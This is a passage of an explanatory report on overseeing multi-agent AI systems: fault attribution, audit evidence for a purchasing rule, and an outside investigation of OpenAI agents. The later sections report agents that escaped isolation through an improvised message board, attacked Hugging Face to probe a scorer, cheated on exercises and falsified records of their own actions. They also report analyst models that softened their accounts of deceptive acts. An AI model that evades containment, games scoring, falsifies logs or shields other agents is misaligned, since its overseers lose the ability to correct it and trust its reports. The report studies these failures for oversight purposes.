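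The last row gives the results of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 over repeated runs on 126 of the original failures, as used by Zhao and colleagues. These models missed the decisive step in about half of the cases, even though the logs have ten steps at most. This is still a large improvement in little more than a year, since GPT-4o had found about 13% of the steps in such cases when it read the whole log at once.

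### Judging each step separately

How a model reads a trace may matter as much as which model is used. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave TRAIL's traces to GPT-5.4 in two ways. When it read a whole trace at once, 29% of the steps it flagged in the research system's traces contained an error, as did 7% of those it flagged in the coding agent's. When it judged each step separately, the figures rose to 82% and 86%. About 29% of all steps in TRAIL contain an error, so reading whole traces did no better than picking steps at random.

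These figures measure precision, and a system can have high precision while missing many errors. The researchers also work for Deepchecks, which sells tools for evaluating AI. Even so, an improvement from 7% to 86% with the same model is large enough to take seriously, and it suggests that a monitor should not rely on a single reading of a long trace.

Some errors are visible only in the run as a whole. In one example, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. The separate checks found the invention and a badly formatted tool call, but missed the agent's poor searches and its failure to change its approach after repeated errors. A second check, of the overall run, found both. The €6,000 payment is another error of this kind, because each step that led to it was acceptable. Madvil and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of check.

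### Where a run was really lost

All these scores assume that people marked the right step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested that assumption by restarting a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs. They call the agent's chance of success from a given point V, and measure how much each step reduces it:

drop at a step = V before the step − V after the step

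The following figures are invented to show how this would look for a purchase.

| Point in the purchase | V | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Request received | 80% | – |
| Intake agent writes the specification | 80% | 0 |
| Research agent relies on last year's price list | 20% | 60 points |
| Ordering agent places the order | 20% | 0 |
| Payment agent finds that the invoice does not match | 0% | 20 points |

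The purchase failed mainly because the research agent used the old prices, but the problem doesn't become visible until the last step, so a reader of the trace could easily blame the wrong step.

Shen and colleagues asked four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in 47 failed agent runs. In 66% of the cases where a model named a step, the agent's chance of success did not fall at that step. Only seven of the 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A person who labelled some of the same runs did not do much better at finding steps where the chance of success fell. Of the ten labels that the researchers could check, half marked steps with no drop.

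With as few as 16 reruns on each side of a step, the researchers could easily have missed a small drop, though probably not a collapse like the one in the example. They also studied a single agent writing code, so the figures may differ for teams of agents. But a practical test supported their findings. Restarting failed runs at the point indicated by the measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting them at a step chosen by a model did not help.

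Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 reruns to analyse one failure, which makes the method expensive. A purchasing department could use it only in a simulation, because rerunning a live workflow would repeat real payments to suppliers.

Researchers can avoid the reruns by planting errors whose location they already know. Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 test, contains 12,326 such failures. Its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). But planted errors may look different from real ones. When Zhao and colleagues planted errors in one set of traces, a trivial check found every one from the marks the editing had left.

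### Who answers for the purchase

Sometimes there is no single right answer about which agent was at fault. Suppose the research agent uses an expired quote, and the payment agent fails to do its job of comparing the invoice with the current quote. Zhang and colleagues would attribute the failure to the research agent because it made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the payment agent because the purchase could still have been saved until that agent missed its check. Chen and colleagues' definition suits a company better if the company has clearly assigned the check, because this definition identifies the control that failed.

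Neither definition fits the payment for "seals and fitting" very well. The owner of the research agent can show that it only read an invoice and sent a message, and the head of accounts, who owns the payment agent, can show that it paid a documented bill within its limit, but the problem would remain.

The department therefore needs one person who is responsible for the purchase as a whole, in addition to the owner of each agent. The register should name that person, who also needs the authority to change how the agents hand work to one another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping people involved in fault attribution, which is sensible because models still miss half of the decisive steps in short logs. A model can suggest which handoff to check first. The person responsible for the purchase can then read the messages on both sides of that handoff and decide whether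 to correct an agent, a permission or the procedure.

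## Collecting and testing compliance evidence

In October, an auditor asks the person responsible for purchasing whether the €10,000 approval rule worked from July to September. Traces and gate decisions help to answer this, but the auditor also needs reason to believe that the records are complete and that the tests run on them make sense. AI agents can do much of the collecting, but the auditor can rely much less on the agents' own account of the results than on the records they fetch.

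### What an auditor accepts

*AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives the clearest definition of good evidence. The PCAOB regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and the standard governs audits of financial reports and the controls behind them. Security certificates and AI laws have their own rules, but any auditor has to ask much the same questions.

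Evidence is relevant if it bears on the control the auditor is testing. Its relevance depends on how the test works, which period the test covers and how detailed the data are. For example, a list of monthly spending per supplier cannot show whether anyone broke a weekly limit.

The reliability of evidence depends on its source. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above the company's own records, and evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly. Originals are more reliable than copies, and a company's data are more reliable if the company controls its systems well. A statement that the bank sends to the auditor is therefore better evidence of a payment than a PDF saved by the payment agent.

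Sufficiency concerns the amount of evidence. Riskier matters need more evidence, but the PCAOB warns that collecting more of the same evidence cannot make up for its poor quality. For example, 200 approvals recorded in a spreadsheet that anyone can edit are not much better evidence than 20.

For the PCAOB, evidence also includes information that contradicts the company's claims. An agent told to "collect proof that the approval rule worked" may reasonably return only the approvals it finds, so the department should ask for every order that needed an approval, whether or not it got one.

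Three different things can end up in the same evidence file, and an AI agent can make them look alike.

| | Example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | The ordering system's entry for a €6,000 order | Someone changed it, or others are missing |
| Test of the control | A calculation that this order took the week's total to €12,000, and a search for the approval | It checks the wrong thing |
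| Summary | "The approval control worked throughout the quarter" | It claims more than the test found |

The PCAOB does not let auditors conclude that a control works solely because the company's staff say it does. An agent's summary deserves no more trust than the staff's word. It can help the auditor find the right records, but the auditor still has to look at them.

### The €10,000 rule, step by step

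Suppose the purchasing department placed 12,500 orders in the quarter. The department first maps the rule to a control, in this case the gate that checks orders before they go out. The rule leaves several details open, so the department decides that a week starts on Monday, that an order counts on the day it goes out, that two suppliers with the same owner count as one, and that only three named managers may approve. A language model could propose these definitions, but a person should settle them because each one changes which orders count as breaches.

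Some rules are harder to turn into software checks. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) works through its own example of a purchasing agent, in which software can enforce approval thresholds. It leaves the fair ranking of suppliers to human judgement, with periodic audits afterwards.

Next, the department has to find the systems that hold the records. The orders are in the ordering system and most approvals are in the gate's log, but the gate was down for two days in August, when managers approved orders by email. The staff directory shows who had authority to approve orders on each date. An agent that can search several systems is useful because nobody would have set up a connection to a manager's inbox for two days of approvals.

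The export of order records has to start on Monday 29 June 2026 rather than Wednesday 1 July. A €6,000 order on that Monday and another to the same supplier on Thursday 2 July together break the rule, but an export that starts on 1 July contains only the second. The export should also record the query, the time and the number of orders returned. To check for missing orders, the department compares the export with supplier invoices and bank statements.

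A short program then runs the test. It keeps a running total for each supplier and week, and finds 240 orders that took or kept the total above €10,000. For each order, it checks that an approval exists and names that order and amount, that the manager had authority that day, and that the approval came before the order went out. An AI agent can help prepare the inputs by linking each August email to an order and suggesting which supplier entries may belong to the same firm. A person should confirm both.

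Of the 240 orders, 231 pass. The other nine go on a list of exceptions.

| Exception | Orders | What a person has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval came after the order went out | 4 | Whether all four date from the August outage |
| No approval found | 2 | Whether nobody approved, or the record is lost |
| Approval names a different amount | 2 | Whether the order changed after the approval |
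| Manager had no authority that day | 1 | Whether the staff directory was out of date |

The final file contains the rule, the definitions, the gate's settings throughout the quarter, the export, the program, all 240 results and the explanations of the nine exceptions. An agent can assemble the file and write a summary that links each sentence to its supporting records. The auditor can use the program and the export to repeat the test independently, which PCAOB calls reperformance.

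Testing every order catches exceptions that a sample could miss. If the auditor had picked 25 of the 240 orders at random, the chance of missing all nine exceptions would have been more than one in three, and the chance of missing both orders without any approval would have been 80%. Somebody would also have had to add up all 12,500 orders to find the 240 before drawing the sample.

### Why a clean result may not be enough

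The PCAOB explicitly allows auditors to test every item when software can do it effectively. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) adds rules for "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic records. The amendments apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first year covered for many companies. They do not address artificial intelligence specifically.

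In one of the PCAOB's examples, which resembles the purchasing department's work, an auditor uses software to match every approved purchase order to an invoice and a payment. The same analysis might show how much money goes to new suppliers, which helps the auditor decide where to look for problems. An analysis used for two purposes has to achieve both. A match between an order and a payment does not show, for instance, that anyone with authority approved the order.

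Several commenters on the draft asked whether an auditor could stop if a test of the whole population found nothing wrong, but the PCAOB declined to guarantee this. In its example, software matches the quantities a company invoiced to the quantities it shipped, and the auditor may still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' orders and records of the cash received. This is sensible because a perfect match between two of the company's own databases shows only that they agree, which they would also do if a single program wrote the same false figure to both.

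The auditor also has to test whether the company's data are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them so. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors falling short on this when they used such software, and the PCAOB's investor advisers worry about overreliance on data that companies produce. If the company received an outside document electronically, such as an invoice, and stored it, the auditor has to understand how the company handled the file and check either that nobody changed it or that the controls against changes work.

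When the software flags exceptions, the auditor must determine whether they point to errors in the accounts or to a weakness in the company's controls. The PCAOB permits auditors to investigate similar exceptions as a group. The four late approvals could form one group if the August outage explains all of them. The two missing approvals do not belong in that group, but an agent asked to write a tidy explanation might well include them.

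### Tying an approval to a person and an order

Two of the nine exceptions had an approval for the wrong amount. Koch and Wellbrock propose a "minimum action-evidence bundle" of seven items that an organisation should keep for every agent action that has an external effect. The right-hand column shows these items for an order that passed the test.

| Item | For a €6,000 order to supplier 118 |
|---|---|
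| Identity and authority | Ordering agent, acting for Jana Novak, with a limit of €7,000 per order |
| Rule and decision | Weekly spending rule, version 4: refer to a person |
| State before the action | €6,000 already ordered this week; supplier list of 3 August |
| Proposed action | 60 pump seals, €6,000, supplier 118 |
| Outcome of the check | Eva Horak, head of purchasing, approved at 10:12 on Thursday |
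| Effect outside | Purchase order 9026 |
| Link to the trace | Run 3140, with optional proof that the gate ran |

Koch and Wellbrock describe two failures that such a bundle would expose. In one, a purchasing agent pauses for approval and saves the approval code, but does not record who gave it, what the budget and supplier records showed at the time, or which run it belongs to. The purchase may have been proper, but nobody can prove it later. In the other, the agent relies on an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that is not approved. A rule about approved suppliers existed, but the software did not apply it when the agent sent the order.

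An order can also differ from its approval. Horak might approve an order for €6,000, but then the supplier raises its price and the agent sends an order for €9,000 with the same approval code. A test that checks only for an approval code will pass it. To prevent this, the approval can include a fingerprint of the exact order, calculated as in a hash chain, and the ordering system can reject any order that doesn't match.

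Koch and Wellbrock derived the bundle from 24 research papers, standards and similar sources and ran no experiments. They expect companies that keep complete bundles to settle disputes more cheaply, but leave that for others to test. The list is convincing because each item covers something an auditor would plausibly ask about. But like any log, a bundle cannot show an order that nobody recorded.

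### Fixed connectors and AI agents

Companies such as Drata and Vanta sell software that connects to a customer's systems, collects records and checks them repeatedly. Much of this work needs no language model. A fixed connector runs the same query on another system every day, for example to list the employees who can approve orders, and stores the result. Such connectors are predictable and inexpensive to run.

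An AI agent is more useful where the records are untidy or the question changes. It can read a new contract, compare a policy with a rule, or look for an approval that someone gave in an email. Delve, a start-up that sells help with security certificates, claims to offer both kinds of automation. It says it has more than 600 automated tests and that its AI completed 70% of one customer's security questionnaire, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Answering a questionnaire is a text task, and the remaining 30% may include the questions that take longest.

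No independent study appears to have measured how accurately compliance products collect and test evidence, or how much time they save. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that compliance professionals see significant benefits from AI, but advises scepticism about vendors' claims. The closest controlled studies, cited in Ohm's *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), found that law students worked faster with AI tools and did better on most tasks. Drafting legal text is a rather different skill from testing compliance evidence, such as finding nine faulty approvals among 12,500 orders.

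A company can test an agent's accuracy fairly cheaply using records from a past quarter in which its staff have already found the exceptions by hand. It could remove the staff's findings, run the agent on the records, and count how many exceptions the agent finds and how many it reports wrongly. The results apply only to similar records, but a buyer would learn more from them than from a vendor's percentage.

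### Evidence that misleads

An AI agent that has to complete a file may fill a gap by inventing evidence. If it is asked for the approval of each of the 240 orders, it might write a short memo for an order that has no approval, or give the date of a neighbouring order's approval. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, so a well-written fabrication could pass an audit if nothing else looked odd. The safest arrangement is for the agent to supply only the number of each record. Ordinary software then fetches the record from the original system and marks the order as an exception if no record has that number. The agent should not have permission to write to the systems it collects from.

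Genuine evidence can also come from the wrong time. A screenshot of the gate's settings on 5 October shows a limit of €10,000 that day, but someone may have raised it to €50,000 for most of August. The PCAOB notes that auditors who watch a procedure likewise learn only about the moment they watched, and that people may behave differently when observed. A record of every change to the settings covers the whole quarter. Daily copies do too, unless someone changes a setting and reverts it between copies.

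A passing test of the wrong control is hard to spot because all the records are real. Suppose a program checks that every single order above €10,000 has an approval. It finds 30 such orders, all approved, and reports 100% compliance, but it misses a €12,000 purchase split into three orders of €4,000. Another year of results from the same test would not reveal the gap. Before the test runs on real data, somebody should try it on a few invented breaches, including a split order and a late approval, to confirm that it flags them.

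The last problem arises when an agent documents its own conduct. If the payment agent compiles the file on payments, a misunderstanding of the rules that led it to make an incorrect payment may also lead it to classify that payment as correct. It also chooses which records to include. The PCAOB's preference for independent sources suggests using a different collector and records that the payment agent did not write. The file can still include the payment agent's explanation of why it acted, provided it is labeled as such and kept separate from the records.

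### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the compliance start-up Delve of several of these failures. DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that then approved them without proper checks, and told clients they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations concern SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on how a service company protects data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security.

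Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the evidence pointed to an attacker who bought Delve's service under false pretences, stole internal data and used it in a smear campaign, Hindustan Times reported. The company called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Kaushik also apologised to customers, saying Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. He offered free repeat audits and announced a new network of auditors. By then the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways with Delve.

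One allegation in the dispute is that different clients received identical audit reports. Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. That is possible, and similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because two honest companies that use the same template and cloud service will produce very similar text. It would be stronger evidence if the dates, settings and names behind a conclusion did not exist in the client's own systems. A client can check this before the dispute ends by picking ten conclusions in its report and asking for the source record behind each.

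Clients have good reason to check, because companies that rely on flawed certificates may be liable, according to IANS. Inc. reported that three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to other platforms.

The allegation about Delve is that one company supplied both the evidence and the auditor's conclusion. Whether or not it is true, such an arrangement is a risk across the industry, because the auditor is supposed to notice when the evidence is bad. If the auditor's fee or report text comes through the platform, buyers should find out how the auditor obtained the records and whether it ran its own tests.

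### If compliance becomes cheap

Checking 12,500 orders by hand at five minutes each would take about 1,040 hours, so nobody used to ask for it. A program does it in minutes. If AI makes other kinds of evidence as quick to collect, lawmakers could ask for evidence that would have been unreasonable to require before. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) goes further and argues that automation will become the only feasible way for AI systems to comply with AI regulation, because the systems change too quickly and the rules are too extensive for manual work.

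*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* develops the argument in most detail. Its two authors say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. To show how expensive rules can be, they cite an official estimate that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with California's consumer privacy law. They argue that AI agents will increasingly be able to run safety tests, compile the required reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators, so a rule that is too expensive today may be affordable in a few years.

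They propose that a law could take effect only when software can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting, without authorisation, AI models that cost more than $10 million to train and that could substantially help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Finding out whether a model is that dangerous now takes a lot of experts' time, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would start a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test exists with these properties:

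- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the law does not cover, and misses at most 1% of those it does.
- Every affected firm can buy it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily understand and review.

Existing laws often spare small firms by covering only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A trigger would instead cap the cost of compliance for every firm the law covers. With a trigger in place, software developers would also know that a market for compliance tools is coming. The paper adds that firms using an approved tool properly could receive fewer inspections, or be presumed compliant unless a regulator showed otherwise. Firms that fed the tool misleading information would lose this protection.

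The most serious objection is that a dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that tests for it, leaving the law inactive when people need it most. The paper concedes this and argues that whether to accept that risk depends on how much policymakers fear regulating too late compared with too early.

The 1% limits also look hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of the covered models, the government would need to test it on about 300 models known to be covered, and the tool would have to catch all of them. Fewer than 300 models probably cost over $10 million to train and can help someone make a pathogen, so the government would have to accept a weaker guarantee or use artificial test cases. The trigger should arguably also require the tool to keep the records behind its summary, so that an official reviewing a wrong result can check it against them.

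Legal protection for users of a tool creates another difficulty: if passing the test brings fewer inspections, firms have an incentive to pass it even in ways that don't reduce the danger. Under the paper's proposal, approved tools should resist manipulation, and competition among several vendors would ideally keep prices down. But competition may make manipulation worse if firms can choose the most lenient approved tool.

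Ohm goes further than the Institute's paper and expects the cost of compliance to fall so close to zero that lawmakers can ignore it when they debate new rules. He argues that compliance is mostly simple legal work and that AI can at least partly automate every supposedly burdensome duty in the EU's AI Act. But partial automation may save little if an expert has to check the whole task, even when AI does 90% of it.

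Ohm also responds to people who think AI makes too many mistakes for compliance work. He argues that if they are right, AI that cannot manage even simple paperwork clearly needs regulation. That may be so, but it would not make the regulation cheap, so critics could still object to its cost.

His definition of cost is also narrow, because it covers paperwork and the judgement that goes into it but not the changes in behaviour a law requires. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of the Institute's argument, acknowledges that some of regulation's other costs may be hard to reduce through automation and that compliance remains a real expense for now. The longer paper gives the example of a rule that makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, a delay that software can't shorten.

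Ohm himself worries that cheap compliance could encourage laws too complicated for people to understand, which would create more opportunities for fraud. He also accepts that software cannot fully automate a rule that requires people to consult one another or a board to examine a decision. The €10,000 rule is one such rule. An agent can collect all 240 approvals in an afternoon, but if a manager needs ten minutes to consider each order properly, the approvals still take 40 hours a quarter.

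## AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

Three people investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. The records were far too long to read, so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents and often lacked an auditor's usual option of checking a doubtful summary against the records. They published an unusually frank account of the results.

The agents under investigation had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that OpenAI used to test its models. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated anyway through an improvised message board. From 8 to 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many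 had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, which some early press accounts gave as the motive. Press counts of the agents also vary, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* mentions "thousands" on the message board.

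### Three investigators and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, each time because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their draft.

| Main days on site | Transcripts available | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | A draft without confident conclusions |
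| 5–6 August | About 285 | A clearer picture, but most of the activity related to the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete data for the period |

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read three or four.

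The investigators instead used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed other agents. By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself a lot to read, was often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered most.

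### How the agents sorted the records

The message board had about 1.2 million entries. The investigators first sorted these by form, using simple text patterns that agents helped to write. Nearly nine in ten entries were fragments of about 5,900 files. The patterns divided most of the rest into questions, shared information, results, coordination and automatic logs, but left about 82,000 unsorted. The investigators looked at samples from each category of messages but did not have time to inspect every pattern.

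The investigators ran twelve "classifier sweeps" over the transcripts, each looking for one behaviour, such as joining the attack, deceiving people or trying to warn them. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The figure of 700 attackers is a model's count from one of these sweeps. The investigators had little time to read the results of some of the other sweeps, including one on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

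Sorting messages by subject was harder because the agents wrote in abbreviations that made little sense out of context. So for each section of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read, and summarised what they meant in context. An analysis agent created 56 categories of work, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned the messages to them. Terra often confused attempts to alter transcripts with attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two groups in their charts. They did this work at the last minute and never checked exactly what context Terra had received.

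### What the investigators could check

The investigators could check some of the work numerically. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so an analysis agent wrote a program to estimate those times from moments in the transcripts when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test the program, the investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and compared it with the program's estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates broadly matched them.

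The investigators also tested whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for nearly all the rest, so the investigators concluded that their final set covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board during the period. The same kind of test had shown that the earlier set of 285 transcripts was incomplete, when the agent could identify who wrote only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six, so the agent had missed half of those it could have found. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

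The methodology appendix reports no comparable accuracy test for the sweeps. The investigators relied on reading many messages and transcript passages themselves. An agent had selected most of the passages, some were random, and OpenAI's researchers had pointed out a few. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that they did their best to check the most important claims by hand. They also tried to make the agents present their evidence clearly enough for a person to follow the argument.

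### Missing data, invented differences and a charitable reader

The analysis agents made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences that did not exist. The investigators expect they missed other errors.

The first sweep for deception did not detect that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The investigators found this during follow-up work and added a sweep for it, which identified at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The added sweep also missed some cases, including falsified entries by the agent that had set up the message board. The investigators saw only small, obvious tests among the falsified entries, but could not rule out subtler ones.

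Counts also depended on the instructions. According to one sweep, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol reported the event but did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive.

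The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the behaviour. It replied that the first analysis agent might have overstated the case's seriousness, because the agent under investigation had approval from others on the message board and might have thought it had the project owner's permission too. The approval came from fellow attackers, who had no authority to give it. An organisation that used the second agent as a quality check would have made its account more misleading.

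Better instructions improved the results somewhat, but the investigators think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators also used for most of their analysis. The investigators were therefore relying on Sol to report activity in which agents running on the same model had cooperated with others, despite recognising that it was unwanted.

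The investigators did not notice Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Cotra told Axios that they do not believe it deceived them but cannot confirm this. The investigators also worried that reading about agents helping one another might make Sol more inclined to do the same.

In the case of the harmful change, the analysis agents may simply have repeated another agent's justifications after reading hundreds of pages of them. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception. But a model that wanted to protect other agents could produce the same text, so the investigators cannot tell from the write-up alone whether this was deliberate. They could go back to the transcript for this event, but not for every event that Sol had judged unimportant, which would include any it had deliberately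 left out.

### How far to trust the findings

Wijk and colleagues conclude that their inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. They are also less confident in its findings than in findings about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

Both points seem right, though the first shows only that the alternative was a very small sample, not that the AI analysts read well. Reading three or four complete transcripts would have given the investigators reliable detail about what a few agents did, but little about how hundreds of them divided up the work. A flawed reading of everything was probably more useful for understanding that division of work.

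The second conclusion affects some findings more than others. Claims that something happened are fairly safe once somebody has checked them, because a person can look up the messages an agent quotes. Counts such as the 700 attackers are less certain, although an error of about a hundred would not change the overall account much. Claims that something was rare are the weakest. The investigators report that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, and that only three to six briefly considered alerting a human and none did. These findings rest mostly on the sweeps not turning up more cases, and the first sweep for deception had missed the falsified records.

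The findings depended on the fuller data as much as on the AI. According to Greenblatt, the investigators learned about the falsified records and the broad structure of the agents' projects only on the third visit, and didn't understand much of this until the last day of that visit. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, they would have missed these findings despite having the same analysis model.

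METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite, also found agents considerably less reliable than human experts and worse at making judgements. It covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Because METR was behind both reports, the second does not independently confirm the first. But the second report does give concrete examples, and the invented differences between datasets are hard to explain as a matter of opinion.

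More capable analysts may not solve the problem, because the agents under investigation will also improve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to Sol, so analysts and attackers were roughly matched. Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than the help AI gives. He adds that future cases may be harder, since the agents in this one reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people.

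Most organisations will face much smaller inquiries. A purchasing department looking into one bad payment may have only three traces, which its staff should read in full.

### Who set the terms

The report's title calls the investigation independent, which some readers disputed. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. But OpenAI's agents had used unapproved message boards since May, and they broke into more of the company's own systems after 13 July. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour in this incident. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation.

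On 28 July, just before the first visit, METR published its view of what a full investigation requires (summarised by The Decoder). The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of those requirements.

| What METR asks for in a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | Slightly over 90% of the message-board activity in the period |
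| Interviews with staff | Longer conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the causes were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, with writing in between |

METR also accepts that a narrower first inquiry can establish basic facts sooner, and this one did. But OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided where the inquiry would stop.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the credits.

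Future access probably puts more pressure on the investigators than the credits do. They admit that they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after an incident, and that this influenced their drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board used to check them. At least one fact in the transcripts has outside support, because Hugging Face also reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

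To its credit, OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own investigation was still under way. It gave them over a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and kept adding data when they found gaps. The investigators called this an excellent precedent. OpenAI reports that it also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report does not give the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

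OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the affected system offline. Testing resumed two days later, and the agents set up a new message board the next day. The monitoring tool had worked, but the escalation failed, and the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the agents' communication was.

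OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It argues that its public products' safeguards, which it had switched off for the test, would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the hacking classifiers among those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside the scope of their inquiry.

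## Whether an overseeing agent is independent of what it watches

The Hugging Face investigators relied on a model that had also run some of the attacking agents. The purchasing department would have a milder version of this problem if its monitor and payment agent ran on the same model or on similarly trained models. If the payment agent accepts a forged letter about a supplier's change of bank, the monitor may accept it too.

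An overseeing agent is independent if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the agents it watches and it does not judge those agents leniently. There is evidence against both conditions holding, but some of it is much stronger than the rest.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose the department's monitor misses 20 of every 100 bad runs. The department adds a second monitor with the same miss rate and investigates any run that either one flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss 20% of the 20 runs that the first missed, so four will go undetected. If they miss exactly the same runs, all 20 will go undetected.

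The correlation of their errors, ρ, shows where a pair lies between these extremes. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If each monitor misses a share m of the bad runs, then:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 runs in 100.

| Correlation of errors | Bad runs both miss, out of 100 | Extra runs the second monitor catches |
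|---|---|---|
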